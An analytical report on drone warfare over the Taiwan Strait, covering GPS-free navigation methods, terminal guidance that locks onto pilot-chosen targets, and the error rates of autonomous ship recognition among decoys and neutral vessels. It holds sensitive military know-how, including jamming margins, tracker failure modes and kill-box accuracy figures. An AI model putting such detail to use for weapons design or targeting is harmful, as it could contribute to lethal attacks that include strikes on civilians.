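The other way is to compare the camera's picture with a stored map. This gives an actual position, so the error does not grow with distance. Taiwan's Aerospace Industrial Development Corporation (AIDC), which develops the island's fighter jets, has been adapting such a system from the US company Vantor, formerly Maxar Intelligence. Vantor's software compares live video with a three-dimensional model of the terrain to compute the camera's position. The trade magazine GPS World puts the error at under 10 m, with terrain data accurate to 3 m. Focus Taiwan's *AIDC partners with Vantor to sharpen drone positioning* (2025) puts it at under 7 m in all directions and adds that the system needs no costly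 anti-jamming antennas.

AIDC demonstrated its version, AIxVNAV, on 29 May 2026 at a drone research center in Chiayi County, in southwestern Taiwan. Washinmura's *AIDC Develops GPS-Independent Drone Visual Navigation System for Dual-Use* (2026) reports that a drone with a low-cost camera flew its mission without GPS, and that the flight "verified centimeter-level target positioning". That figure refers to the location of objects in the camera's view and is little evidence of how well the drone knew its own position. Terrain data accurate to 3 m could hardly place a target to the centimeter without some other reference, such as surveyed markers. Neither Washinmura nor the Malaysian trade site Air Times, which draws on AIDC's statement, names the aircraft, gives the aircraft's navigation error or mentions any flying over the sea. DIGITIMES's *Taiwan's AIDC sees homegrown drone complete GPS-denied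 flight tests* reports that the system has since passed another test, in a competition.

This is still progress for Taiwan. In September 2025, AIDC's general manager, Tsao Chin-ping, said Taiwan had yet to overcome the problem of poor precision without GPS, according to Taiwan News. Attack drones hidden around the island might have to fly 100 km or more over land to reach the west coast, possibly under jamming all the way. A system like AIxVNAV could get them to the coast with a position error of a few meters. It could also measure the wind on the way by comparing ground speed with airspeed. If that reduced the error in the wind estimate at sea to 2 m/s, the 8 km position error would shrink to 3.2 km.

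Weather and combat could weaken visual navigation even over land. Air Times lists fog, smoke, darkness and changes in the terrain among the causes, and a bombarded coast would have plenty of smoke and rubble. Vantor's *Maxar Partners with AIDC to Accelerate the Resilience of Taiwan’s UAV Industry* (2025) says the software works at night and at low altitude without extra hardware.

Over open water, the map contains nothing to match. Waves move and change shape, so successive camera frames share few fixed points. *Drone Carrier* (2025), a paper on pairing drone boats with aircraft, finds that open sea may lack the features that camera methods need. A drone flying at 30 m could point its camera back at the coast, but it would lose sight of the beach about 20 km out.

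Navigation without satellite positioning can be inaccurate even on sheltered water. *The Coastline as a Structural Constraint* (Benham and Mangelson, 2026) cites a test on an inland waterway in which two versions of a widely used camera-and-inertial method drifted by 55 m and 209 m over 2.5 km. If the error kept growing at the same rate, it would reach 1.8 to 6.7 km after 80 km. In another test the paper cites, a boat's error rose from about 1 m near the bank of a calm river to over 20 m in the middle. Those boats were close to land, but a drone halfway to the fleet would not be.

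### Magnetism, stars and radio

A drone can use the Earth's magnetic field to navigate over sea as well as land. Rocks in the crust make the field slightly stronger or weaker from place to place, typically by 10 to 100 nanotesla over a few kilometers, against a total of 25,000 to 65,000 nanotesla. The drone can measure these variations along its route and match them to a magnetic map to find its position. The method works in the dark and in cloud, and it is very hard to jam.

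*Quantum-assured magnetic navigation achieves positioning accuracy better than a strategic-grade INS* (Muradoğlu, Johnsson and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of a magnetic navigation system over more than 6,700 km of flying near Griffith, Australia. The researchers work for Q-CTRL, which developed the system. Its sensor shines light through rubidium vapor, whose atoms respond to the strength of the magnetic field. On the best flight, the final error was 22 m, or 0.006 percent of the distance flown. The system's position errors were consistently at least 11 times smaller than those of an expensive inertial system that also received speed measurements, and up to 46 times smaller in one configuration. The software could start from a position that was off by as much as 4 km, which is about the accuracy a cheap drone could achieve with a compass.

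It is less clear whether magnetic navigation would work on a cheap drone over the strait. The sensor head weighs only 70 g, but a complete system might take up 4.2 liters, and the one in the trials included a high-end inertial unit. The aircraft's own metal and electronics can disturb the field 100 to 1,000 times more than the rocks do. Muradoğlu and colleagues corrected for this with software that learns the aircraft's magnetic effects in flight, but they tested it on a Cessna over land.

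Taiwan would also need a good magnetic survey of the strait. In *Belief-Driven Quantum Magnetometer Control for GPS-Denied Navigation*, one map matched the field measured in flight to within about 3 nanotesla. For a stress test, the researchers made a cruder map by filling in the gaps between survey lines. Its error was about 20 nanotesla, which could hide the weaker magnetic features.

A star camera can work over the sea as well as over land if clouds don't block the stars. It finds its position by measuring the angle between known stars and the vertical, and each sixtieth of a degree in that angle corresponds to one nautical mile (1.85 km). This is difficult because the vertical is hard to measure accurately. An accelerometer with an error of a thousandth of gravity misjudges it by about 0.06°, which puts the calculated position more than 6 km off. On a small drone, a star camera would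 be more useful as a compass. It could remove most of the 2.8 km sideways error on a clear night, but a drone flying low under cloud could not use it.

Radio beacons on Taiwan could partly replace satellite positioning. A drone 80 km from a 500-watt beacon would receive a signal about 60,000 times stronger than a GPS satellite's, so a jammer would need that much more power to have the same effect. But Muradoğlu and colleagues point out that beacons can also be jammed and spoofed. The beacons would have to be on hills or airborne to reach a low-flying drone at the far edge of the outer zone, and the PLA could locate them by their transmissions.

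Doppler radar measures the drone's speed over the surface from the change in frequency of the echo, so the measurement does not depend on knowing the wind. Over water it measures speed relative to moving waves, so some error would remain. The radar's transmissions could also reveal the drone to the fleet.

### Boats and underwater drones

A drone boat making 50 km/h would need 96 minutes to travel 80 km, so its navigation errors have more time to grow. Currents push it off course as wind does an aircraft. If the boat's estimate of the current is wrong by half a meter per second, it will be nearly 3 km off when it arrives. But a boat can carry a heavier and better inertial system, and if it sets out from the east coast and goes around the island, it can follow the shore for much of the way.

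Benham and Mangelson developed two methods for navigating near the coast, with some funding from the US Office of Naval Research. One scans the shoreline with a laser and fits the scan to a coastline drawn from satellite images. The other uses only a camera, estimating the distance to the shoreline from its position in the image. It combines many such estimates into a small local map and fits that to the coastline. In tests over nearly 5 km of coastal water, the laser method was consistently more accurate than standard methods, and the camera method kept the error from growing indefinitely. Radar can be used in a similar way. In one study they cite, radar matching gave an error of 3.5 m over 650 m, but the test took place on the same lake where the researchers had trained the software.

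A flying drone could also guide the boat. In *AUSLUN*, Yang, Jia and colleagues (2026) describe a drone that hovers near the coast, searches for a vessel with a zoom camera, measures the vessel's direction and distance, and steers a boat to it without satellite positioning. They demonstrated the system against a stationary vessel. Against a landing fleet, the drone would need a clear view of the ships and a working link to the boat.

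Underwater drones lose GPS as soon as they dive, even without jamming. The usual substitute is sonar that bounces sound off the seabed and measures the drone's speed from the change in pitch. The strait suits this method because most of it is less than 100 m deep. If the speed is accurate to 1 percent, the drone will be about 400 m off after 40 km, plus any error from its compass. It could surface briefly for a satellite fix, but that would risk detection, and it might not receive a signal near the fleet.

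### How much accuracy each zone needs

Under the CNAS plan, outer-zone drones fly toward a rough, predicted position of the fleet. If the fleet turns by 30° just after a drone is launched, a ship moving at 30 km/h will be about 7 km from its predicted position when the drone arrives 27 minutes later. If the drone's own navigation is off by 4 km, the combined error is typically about 8 km, because the squares of independent errors add. A navigation-grade inertial system would only reduce this to about 7 km, so better navigation helps much less than a more recent report of where the ships are. If the fleet is spread over 20 km, a drone with either navigation system would probably arrive among the ships or near the edge of the fleet, and would then have to find a ship.

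The table gives the estimated error in each zone for a drone with a wind estimate accurate to within 2 m/s and a compass error of 2°.

| Flight | Time without GPS | Likely error |
|---|---|---|
| FPV drone, 5 km at 100 km/h | 3 minutes | 0.4 km |
| Medium-range attack drone, 40 km at 180 km/h | 13 minutes | 2 km |
| Minelaying multirotor, 40 km at 60 km/h | 40 minutes | 5 km |
| Long-range attack drone, 80 km at 180 km/h | 27 minutes | 4 km |
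| Drone launched from 1,000 km away at 180 km/h | 5.5 hours | 53 km |

On the beach and over the last 5 km, pilots can steer by the camera image, so drones there hardly need autonomous navigation. In the middle zone, an attack drone may have a pilot for only part of the flight. A compass, an airspeed sensor and an accurate position fix at the coast should get it close enough to see a landing craft, at least in clear weather.

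Minelaying is the more demanding task there, though it looks simpler. The drone flies slowly, so the wind has longer to push it off course, and a mine dropped 5 km from the intended lane is useless and may endanger Taiwan's own boats. Jam-resistant antennas or shore beacons are most justified for minelayers, which return for more mines and so spread the extra cost over many flights.

Attack drones in the outer zone need autonomous navigation, but cheap sensors may be good enough. A 53 km error would be far too large for a drone launched from 1,000 km away, but GPS might still work for most of the flight. If the drone lost GPS only for the last 100 km, its error would be about 5 km.

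Letting a drone navigate autonomously raises fewer moral questions than letting it choose targets, because people still decide where it goes and what it may attack. The German V-1 flying bomb of 1944 steered by compass and gyroscopes and measured distance with a small propeller in its nose. It killed thousands of civilians because people aimed it at cities, and a pilot on board would not have made those attacks more acceptable. A drone that gets lost at sea will usually run out of fuel over empty water.

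The difference shrinks if the drone also chooses its own target. Commanders may limit such a weapon to a kill box, an area and period in which it may attack. The drone can stay within those limits only if its position estimate is accurate. If the estimate is off by 5 km, or has been spoofed, the drone could attack a fishing boat outside the box while calculating that the boat was inside. Commanders would have to keep the box at least 5 km from civilian shipping, or give the drone better navigation than it needs to find the fleet.

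## Homing on a target a person has chosen

When a drone attacks the fleet, its link to the pilot is usually weakest in the last seconds before impact, when steering matters most. With terminal guidance, the drone steers itself during those seconds toward a target the pilot has already chosen.

### How a lock works

The pilot uses the camera feed to fly toward the target, puts a marker over it and flips a switch. Software stores the small patch of the image under the marker. When the next frame arrives a fraction of a second later, the software searches near the patch's old position for the best match, and it repeats this until impact. The target grows in the image as the drone gets closer, so the software has to keep updating the stored patch. The simplest versions, known as pixel lock, follow a pattern of light and dark without classifying what it shows.

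A second program steers the drone, turning it until the target's direction stops changing. If the drone gets closer while that direction stays constant, it will hit the target. Sailors use the same rule to tell when another ship is on a collision course. A drone that always pointed at a moving target's current position would end up chasing it from behind.

CSIS's 2025 study describes a demonstration by The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company that sells a guidance module for FPV drones. The pilot found a moving truck in a zoomed-in part of the picture and flipped a switch, and a red square appeared around the truck. One algorithm followed the truck and another flew the drone, while a neural network kept redrawing the truck's outline. An NPR reporter watched a similar test in October 2026 (*How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war*, 2026). The pilot let go of the control stick,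 and the drone, which carried no explosive, flew itself to an old car that an employee was driving along a dirt road.

Another Ukrainian system, VGI-9, also helps before the lock. If jamming breaks the link, the drone can hold its height, speed and direction until it has flown through the jamming. After the lock, the pilot can still make small corrections while the link works.

Weapons have homed on chosen targets for decades. A soldier locks the American Javelin anti-tank missile onto a target before firing, and the missile then guides itself. Drones in Ukraine now do this with much cheaper equipment. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, told CSIS that its module, a camera and a small computer board with software, cost about $50 to $100.

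### What the person has decided

A person chooses the target and decides to attack it, and the weapon works out how to reach it. US policy therefore counts such a weapon as semi-autonomous.

Once the link breaks, however, nobody can call the attack off, even if the boat turns out to be picking up survivors. A drone that locks on at 500 m and flies at 100 km/h takes 18 seconds to reach its target. An artillery shell often takes longer than that to land, and its crew cannot recall it either.

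The software can also switch targets by mistake, because it has to find the target again in every video frame. If it locks onto a neighboring boat instead, the drone will attack something no person chose. The mistake would matter little among twenty Chinese landing craft, but it could kill civilians if a fishing boat were nearby.

### Hit rates in Ukraine

The most widely quoted figures come from a March 2025 study for which CSIS interviewed dozens of Ukrainian officials and Ukrainian and American manufacturers. In November 2025, RBC-Ukraine, citing Le Monde, reported test results for The Fourth Law's module.

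| | Figure | Date | Who reports it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate without the aid, most FPV missions | 10–15% | March 2025 | Frontline operators, to CSIS |
| Hit rate without the aid, very skilled pilots | 30–50% | March 2025 | Frontline operators, to CSIS |
| Hit rate with the aid | 70–80% | March 2025 | Military and company interviewees, to CSIS |
| First test launches of The Fourth Law's module | 10 hits out of 10 | November 2025 | Test data, via RBC-Ukraine |
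| Distance at which software recognizes and locks on | 1 km on average in combat, 2 km at best | March 2025 | CSIS, from interviews |
| Distance at which The Fourth Law's module takes over | 500 m | October 2026 | The company, to NPR |
| Added cost per drone | $50–100 | March 2025 | The company, to CSIS |

CSIS is independent of the manufacturers, but it did not measure the hit rates itself. Several interviewees from different organizations agreed on them, though some of those organizations sell the modules. The study did not compare the same pilots attacking the same kinds of target with and without the aid, and units may have given the modules to their best crews. The 70 to 80 percent hit rate may also leave out drones that never got close enough to lock on. If Russian forces stopped three in ten before that point, a 75 percent hit rate after the lock would mean that only 53 percent of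 the drones launched hit their targets.

Skilled pilots also gain less from the aid. A pilot who already hits 40 percent of the time would hit nearly twice as often with it, while one who hits 15 percent of the time would hit five times as often. The ten hits out of ten are consistent with CSIS's figures but add little to them, because a drone with a true hit rate of 75 percent would score ten out of ten in about one of every 18 such tests.

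The module is cheap enough to be worth buying even if the real gain in hit rate were a tenth of the reported one. DroneXL's *Why Are $400 Ukrainian Drones Beating $100,000 American Switchblades?* (2025), citing The Economist, gives $400 as the price of the cheapest Ukrainian attack drones. At a 15 percent hit rate, each hit costs about $2,700 in drones. With a $100 module and a 75 percent hit rate, each hit costs about $670. The module pays for itself if it raises the hit rate from 15 to 19 percent.

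Reporting from 2026 covers how far the technique has spread better than how often it works. In 2024 Ukraine bought 10,000 drones with AI aids, about 0.5 percent of all the drones it bought. Kateryna Bondar, who wrote the CSIS study, told Breaking Defense (2025) that the military probably wanted at least half of its 2025 purchases to have them. *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026) reports that FPV drones got AI terminal guidance on a large scale in 2025. Fixed-wing drones that strike up to about 240 km behind the front got it in 2026 and have been hitting Russian supply convoys since the spring. In June, Euromaidan Press (2026) wrote that a growing share of Ukrainian strike drones could lock on without a live link to a pilot, so a $1.5 million Russian jammer had few signals to block.

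These are journalists' accounts of a war in which both sides publish their successes, but they do suggest progress against moving targets. *Ukraine's AI drones have 18 months to outpace Russia*, a Euromaidan Press article apparently from 2025, still said in its subheading that such drones couldn't hit moving trucks, though VGI-9's makers were already claiming hits on targets moving at up to 80 km/h. A landing craft at 30 km/h is slower than most trucks on an open road.

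### How a lock fails, on land and at sea

CSIS names fog, rain, snow, darkness, decoys and camouflage as the main problems for target recognition in Ukraine. A tracker can also lose a target that drives under trees or behind a building. The sea offers much less cover, though a landing craft could still disappear behind another vessel or smoke. It would probably come out close to where the software predicted, because a loaded craft heading for a beach has little room to turn.

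Smoke would probably be a bigger problem at sea than the lack of cover suggests, because the landing force could lay smoke screens and burning vessels would add to them. If smoke hid the target for more than a second or two, the software might not recognize it when the picture cleared, since the target would look larger and have a different shape in the image.

Glare would be worse in the afternoon, because drones launched from Taiwan's west coast would fly roughly west, with their cameras pointing toward the sun and its reflections on the water. In the morning the sun would be behind them. The PLA could choose an afternoon landing for this reason, though tides and weather would limit the choice. Spray on the lens of a low-flying drone would similarly obscure its view at any hour.

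A boat's wake is bright and moves with it, which makes the boat easier to find. But a simple tracker could drift from the boat onto the wake and steer the drone into the water behind the stern. Landing craft of the same type also look nearly identical, so the tracker could switch to the wrong one when two cross in the picture.

A neural network that recognizes the whole boat should resist some of these errors if its developers have trained it on boats. The Fourth Law trained its network on combat footage, and the company's head of testing listed its targets as vehicles, light armored vehicles, tanks and flying objects. The Institute for the Study of War (2025) notes that people still have to modify and retrain such models for new environments. Taiwan could buy pixel lock largely unchanged, but it would have to adapt a neural network and test it over water.

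### The last 5 km

Pettyjohn and Campbell expect landing craft to cover the last 5 km in waves of about 20, because the beaches are small. They argue for terminal guidance here because those craft may carry jammers, though they think the PLA's long-range jammers would be out of range.

The pilot has to mark the target before the link fails, so the argument depends on how strong those jammers would be, which nobody outside the PLA knows. CSIS reports that many Russian jammers in Ukraine protect only the 200 to 300 m around a valuable vehicle, so a pilot who locks on at 500 m is still outside the jamming. If landing craft carried jammers like these, the Ukrainian modules would be good enough as they are.

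The table is based on the earlier example, in which the jammer on the landing craft has ten times the power of the pilot's transmitter on the beach. A stronger jammer would make a 500 m lock much less useful.

| Jamming the drone's radio can tolerate | Where the link fails if the craft is 5 km out | How near the beach the craft must be for a 500 m lock | How near for a 1 km lock |
|---|---|---|---|
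| Equal to the signal (0 dB) | 3.8 km from the craft | 0.7 km | 1.3 km |
| 17 times the signal (12 dB) | 2.2 km from the craft | 1.2 km | 2.3 km |
| 1,000 times the signal (30 dB) | 0.5 km from the craft | Anywhere in the last 5 km | Anywhere in the last 5 km |

With the weakest radio and a lock range of 500 m, pilots would have to wait to attack until the craft was about 80 seconds from the beach. With the middle radio, they would have a little over two of the ten minutes to attack. Terminal guidance therefore needs either a decent radio or a longer lock range.

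Pilots may be able to lock on from farther away because landing craft are big. The bow of a craft heading for the beach faces the defenders and is perhaps 7 m wide, about four times the width of a car. In clear air it would look as wide at 2 km as a car does at 500 m. If pilots could lock on from 2 km, the middle radio would be enough for almost all of the last 5 km.

Small drones would benefit from the aid even without PLA jamming. Ukrainian pilots told CSIS that their video can arrive two to three seconds late, and in three seconds a landing craft moves 25 m. Ukrainian crews can also learn to use the automatic functions in 30 minutes to a day, which would suit Taiwan, whose conscripts and reservists get uneven training. In Ukraine the aid also helps because drones often lose their link as they descend behind hills or buildings. That advantage would not carry over to the water off Taiwan,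 where an antenna 10 m above a beach has a clear line of sight to the surface for 13 km.

The hit rates may also overstate the drones' effectiveness, because a hit that destroys a truck might only damage a landing craft. According to CSIS, the aid gets a drone to its target but cannot guarantee a hit on a particular weak point.

### Cable, or simply more drones

Optical fiber would also get some drones past the jamming in the last 5 km, but a pilot would have to steer each one all the way to its target.

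Using drones in very large numbers is the stronger alternative. Taiwan wants to buy 208,200 coastal attack drones, which make up nearly all of its planned aerial drone purchases, according to Focus Taiwan's *Thunder Tiger, Shield AI demonstrate mission autonomy software* (2026). Ukrainian forces used an average of more than 200,000 FPV drones a month in 2025, the Australian Army Research Centre reports, so Taiwan's coastal attack drones would last about a month at that rate. But a landing would be over much sooner than the war in Ukraine.

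If it takes five hits to stop one landing craft, stopping a wave of 20 would take 100. The defenders would have to launch about 670 drones at a 15 percent hit rate, or about 130 at 75 percent. Taiwan could supply either number out of 208,200, but finding enough pilots would be harder. If each pilot could fly two attacks in ten minutes, the lower hit rate would require more than 330 pilots near one beach, and the higher rate fewer than 70. Most pilots would also have helpers, and all of these people would be within range of Chinese guns.

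Launching more drones also compensates for misses only if the misses are independent. If each drone has a separate 15 percent chance of hitting, more drones mean more hits. But a jammer that cuts off one drone is likely to cut off others on the same kind of radio, in which case launching another hundred achieves very little.

The defenders would have other weapons at this range. Pettyjohn and Campbell suggest laser-guided rockets at $15,000 to $20,000 each and ground-launched Hellfire missiles at $50,000 to $100,000. Domino Theory reports that in 2026 Taiwanese troops on Kinmen, an island close to the Chinese coast, fired anti-tank weapons at targets offshore to practice against landing craft. None of these weapons needs a radio link to a pilot, so the beach would still be defended if the drones failed.

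### The American drones Taiwan is buying

In 2024 the US government approved selling Taiwan two types of attack drone, Anduril's Altius-600M and AeroVironment's smaller Switchblade 300. Taiwan bought 291 Altius-600Ms that year and received them in 2025, according to Domino Theory.

Taiwan's army first fired the Altius at targets at sea on 3 June 2026. ETtoday's *陸軍天馬操演Altius-600M無人機首度對海打擊 命中率100％* (2026) reports that, by the military's own account, every shot hit. FTV News (2026) reported more than a dozen shots and wrote that the result dispelled rumors that Ukraine had stopped using the drone because of poor accuracy.

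A test like this cannot settle the matter, because the complaints from Ukraine were about jamming, which ETtoday's account of the exercise does not mention. Militarnyi's *SSU Abandons Altius Attack Drones after Failures at Front*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the drones lost communication and missed their targets, and that Ukraine's security service stopped using them in 2024. Anduril says they hit a significant number of Russian targets. Its founder, Palmer Luckey, put the damage at "hundreds of millions of dollars" in March 2025, according to Reuters. In late 2025 Reuters also reported that two Altius drones had crashed in US tests within a month, which raises doubts about their reliability but is little evidence of how they handle jamming. One fell 2.4 km over Eglin Air Force Base in Florida, according to Defence Industry Europe's *Anduril responds to reports of failed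 Altius and Ghost-X tests*.

The Switchblade's record is just as disputed. DroneXL's October 2025 article, again citing The Economist, says that the Switchblade 300, which costs $60,000 to $80,000, struggled against Russian jamming and spoofing. Yuriy Borovyk, a Ukrainian drone developer, said that Switchblades glitched under jamming and did minimal damage. AeroVironment had rejected similar criticism in *Switchblade’s Success in Ukraine* (2024), saying that its drones, including Switchblades, were working in "the most demanding electronic warfare conditions". Both Borovyk and AeroVironment are in the drone business, so neither is a neutral witness.

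Each drone's behavior when its link breaks matters most for a war over the strait. It might continue toward a locked target, circle until the link returns, or abort the attack. The evidence from Ukraine covers only outcomes, such as lost contact and missed targets, so it does not establish which of these the drones did. It does suggest that Ukrainian crews could not count on either model to finish an attack alone.

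Newer versions may cope better with jamming. The US company Skydio told CSIS that its X2 scouting drone failed in Ukraine because it could not change frequency to escape jamming. Skydio visited Ukraine more than 30 times between 2022 and 2024 and built a successor that resists jamming. Another US company, Shield AI, flew its V-BAT drone at a Ukrainian range in 2024 while seven powerful jammers were running. Taiwan could learn more about its 291 Altius drones from one such trial than from more hits without jamming.

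### Ships farther out

Terminal guidance could also help medium-range drones against the large amphibious ships in the middle zone. In the earlier example of a ship 33 km offshore, the link failed 25, 14 or 3 km from the ship, depending on the radio. Even bow-on, an amphibious ship about 30 m wide would look as large from 8 km as a car does from 500 m. A pilot with the best radio could probably mark the ship before losing contact at 3 km, but with the other two, the link would fail while the ship was still too small in the picture or hidden in haze.

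The drone would then have to hold the lock for longer. If the software loses one target in ten over the 18 seconds of a 500 m attack, at the same rate it would lose about 30 percent over one minute and about 60 percent over 160 seconds. A drone flying at 180 km/h would cover 3 km in the minute and 8 km in the 160 seconds. After losing a lock, the drone could look for the same ship near its last position, but it might lock onto a different one.

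In the outer zone, a pilot would seldom have a usable picture of the fleet before the link failed. Even Ukraine's Lyutyi, a drone that has hit Russian oil refineries more than 1,000 km away, still relied on a person for most of the steering in its final approach as of March 2025. Refineries don't move, so planners can write 15 to 20 pages of instructions for a single attack. A drone that arrived among moving ships without a link would have no marked target to follow, so it would have to find one itself.

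## Searching for a ship and choosing it without a person

A fleet at 15 knots (28 km/h) moves about 12 km during a drone's 27-minute flight to the far edge of the outer zone, so a drone without a link has to search for the fleet.

The length of the search depends mostly on how far the drone can see. By the earlier estimate, a drone would typically arrive about 8 km from a ship's actual position, which leaves a circle of 200 km² to search. A drone that flies at 180 km/h and can make out a ship 2 km to either side sweeps 12 km² a minute, so it would need about 17 minutes to cover the circle, or 34 if haze halved its view. It would probably come across some ship sooner, since the fleet would be spread out. With an hour of fuel to spare, the drone would probably have time to find a ship, but finding the right one would be much harder.

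### What each sensor shows

An ordinary video camera shows a ship's shape, color and deck layout, which are the best clues to its type, but it needs daylight and enough pixels. If the camera has 1,920 pixels across a 60° view, each pixel covers about 3 m at a distance of 5 km. An amphibious ship 200 m long and 30 m wide then spans 67 pixels from the side but only 10 from the front, and a landing craft coming head-on spans two. Under a rule of thumb from US Army research in the 1950s, noticing an object takes about two pixels across it, telling its type takes eight and identifying it takes thirteen. A zoom lens puts more pixels on the ship but narrows the view, so the drone searches less water on each pass.

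An infrared camera registers heat, so it works at night and picks out funnels and engine exhausts against the cooler sea, but paint, flags and lettering mostly disappear. Cheap models also have far fewer pixels, often 640 across, and thick fog blocks their view too. *RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains* (2026) notes that infrared pictures taken from drones vary so much with place, weather, time of day and sensor that software trained on one set often performs poorly on another.

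Radar measures a ship's distance and works through darkness, cloud and smoke. The strength of the echo gives a rough idea of size, but a radar small enough for a cheap drone would show most ships as little more than bright dots. Echo strength is also easy to fake. A corner reflector, made of three metal plates that meet like the corner of a box, sends a radar beam straight back to its source. At a typical wavelength of 3 cm, a reflector with edges 1 m long returns as strong an echo as a metal ball 77 m across. Yachts carry small ones so that larger ships will notice them. A drone's radar transmissions can also warn the fleet.

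A radio receiver transmits nothing, so it doesn't reveal the drone's position. Warships' radars have characteristic frequencies and pulse patterns, so a receiver can sometimes distinguish a destroyer from a fishing boat long before a camera shows either. But it measures direction rather than distance, and it loses track of any ship that turns its radar off. It also may not distinguish a ferry carrying tanks from one carrying tourists, because both may use the same navigation radar.

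### Training the software and testing it somewhere else

Developers train recognition software by giving a neural network thousands of pictures in which people have marked and named the objects. They hold some pictures back to test the software.

A Croatian team has built a search system close to what a drone over the strait would need. *Aerial Maritime Vessel Detection and Identification* (Barisic Kulas, Petric and Bogdan, 2025) describes a quadcopter from the team that won a 2023 robotics competition in Abu Dhabi. The contest required a drone to search about 10 km² of sea, without satellite navigation, for one moving boat, using only pictures to identify it. The team trained its network on 24,858 images. About a quarter were computer-generated to add more variety in lighting and angle, and many of the real ones came from cameras on other boats because aerial pictures of boats are scarce.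 In flight, the software marked every boat in view and compared each one's colors and distinctive points with two pictures of the target. A person then had to confirm each find. The software could recognize the boat from behind, but it failed when the boat was far away and brightly lit, because the boat covered too few pixels and the glare shifted its colors.

The test scenes contained two or three boats, while a drone over the strait might have dozens in view. The software also relied on hue, and it discarded white areas because white has no definite hue. Gray, the color of nearly all warships, has no definite hue either, so a military version would have to depend much more on shape.

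Recognition software usually does worse when images differ from those it learned from. *Cross-Dataset Transfer and Unknown-Class Detection in Imbalanced SAR Ship Classification* (Awais, Reggiannini and colleagues, 2026) measured this drop by testing how well six pretrained networks could tell cargo ships, tankers and fishing vessels apart in satellite radar images. The images came from two collections, one with a resolution of about 1.5 m and the other about 20 m. Each network's score was the average of its success rates for the three types of ship, so guessing would score 33 percent.

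On images like those it was trained on, the best network scored 73 percent with the sharper collection and 53 percent with the coarser one. Networks trained on one collection and tested on the other scored at most 46 percent, and several did no better than guessing. One of these, Prithvi, still got 64.5 percent of its answers right, because it labeled almost every ship as a cargo ship and 64.5 percent of the ships were cargo ships. A military buyer who saw only that figure might think the software worked, but it did not recognize a single tanker or fishing vessel.

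Awais and colleagues also removed one type of ship from the training images and tested whether the software's uncertainty could be used to flag such ships as unfamiliar. On a scale where 50 percent is chance, the best method scored 88 percent for tankers in the sharper collection, but no method scored above 58 percent for tankers in the coarser one. Software like this could mislabel, with high confidence, a vessel that the PLA had kept hidden until the war.

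These results probably understate what a well-funded military could do, because the researchers trained only a small final layer of each network. A developer could retrain the whole network on pictures from the drone's own camera. But the test included no warships or decoys, and nobody tried to fool the software.

A commander would want to know how many of the software's detections are false. *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?* (2026) measured this for software that looks for small drones in infrared pictures. On one set of pictures, 3 percent of the detections were false when the software had trained on pictures from the same set, but as many as 76 percent were false when it had trained on other sets. Small drones are harder to see than ships, and the software missed more than half of them even in the first case. The study also found that changing only the camera could lower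 one accuracy score from 0.69 to 0.46. If a shortage forced a Taiwanese manufacturer to switch camera suppliers, it would have to test the recognition software again and perhaps retrain it.

### Twenty targets among a hundred vessels

The PLA would make its ships as hard to recognize as it could. Pettyjohn and Campbell expect it to hide its amphibious ships in a crowded flotilla behind warships, supply ships, decoys and the maritime militia, whose boats often look like fishing vessels. The militia boats would probably carry corner reflectors, false heat sources and transmitters to imitate more valuable ships. The PLA also plans to requisition civilian vessels such as ferries. Neutral merchant ships and fishing boats might still be in the area, especially in the first hours.

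Suppose a drone's search area contains 20 landing ships, which it is meant to attack, and 80 other vessels. Its software correctly flags 90 percent of the landing ships and wrongly flags 10 percent of the other vessels. It therefore flags 18 landing ships and 8 other vessels. About 31 percent of the vessels it flags are wrong targets, even though the software classifies 90 percent of all the vessels correctly. The error rate among flagged vessels is this high because other vessels outnumber landing ships four to one.

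The table varies the example.

| Landing ships among 100 vessels | Landing ships flagged | Other vessels wrongly flagged | Right choices | Wrong choices | Share of choices that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 90% | 10% | 18 | 8 | 31% |
| 5 | 90% | 10% | 4.5 | 9.5 | 68% |
| 60 | 90% | 10% | 54 | 4 | 7% |
| 20 | 90% | 1% | 18 | 0.8 | 4% |
| 20 | 60% | 40% | 12 | 32 | 73% |

The bottom row shows what might happen if smoke, a new camera or fresh paint made the pictures unfamiliar to the software. A drone that picked vessels at random would be wrong 80 percent of the time, so the software would be of little use in those conditions.

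Some wrong choices would also be worse than others. If 20 of the 80 other vessels were neutral and the software spread its mistakes evenly across all 80, two of the eight wrong choices would be neutral ships. About one attack in 13 would then be on people with no part in the war. The other six would be escorts, supply ships, militia boats or decoys. Attacking an escort may still help Taiwan, but a drone used on a decoy is wasted.

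Launching more drones would not average these errors out, because drones with the same software and similar views would tend to flag the same eight wrong vessels and miss the same two landing ships. Adding a second kind of sensor could help more. One option is to flag a vessel only when a camera and a radio receiver both identify it as a landing ship. If each sensor performed as in the first row and their errors were independent, together they would flag 16 landing ships and about one other vessel. In practice their errors would overlap, and they would miss a landing ship that had switched off its radar.

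Better sensors may not reveal whether a requisitioned ferry is carrying troops, because a ferry with a tank battalion below deck can look just as it did on its last commercial trip. A person looking at the same picture would not know either, unless other intelligence had tracked the ferry from the port where the troops boarded. Calibre Defence's *Russia's V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* describes a similar problem on land, where software can learn to spot armored vehicles because they look like nothing else nearby, but both armies also move in civilian vehicles.

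### Attacking any ship in the zone

Pettyjohn and Campbell would avoid most of this difficulty by having drones use their own sensors to attack any ship they met in the outer zone. They argue that singling out amphibious ships and destroyers would require live tracking and long-range communications, which Taiwan should not count on. They accept that attacking any ship uses weapons less efficiently and call for "unrestricted strikes on any ship approaching Taiwan". Drone boats would follow programmed routes and use cameras and radar to find targets inside kill boxes.

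| | Choosing among ships | Attacking any ship in the zone |
|---|---|---|
| What the software must tell apart | Landing ships from escorts, ferries, militia boats, decoys and neutral ships | Ships from waves, wrecks, islands and Taiwan's own boats |
| Pictures needed for training | Each important type of Chinese ship, from many angles and in many conditions | Ships in general |
| Navigation | Good enough to find the fleet | Also good enough to stay inside the zone |
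| Who separates enemy ships from neutral ones | Partly the software, during the attack | Commanders, when they set the zone and its hours |

Attacking any ship is much easier for the software than telling ships apart, but the share of attacks that fall on neutral ships then depends on how many are in the zone. If 20 of the 100 vessels were neutral, one attack in five would be on a neutral ship. If 18 of those 20 had fled, leaving two among 82 vessels, it would be one in 41, a smaller share than with the discriminating software in the more crowded sea. Commanders would therefore need to know which ships were in the zone while the PLA was attacking their radars and communications. These figures don't settle whether such attacks would be lawful.

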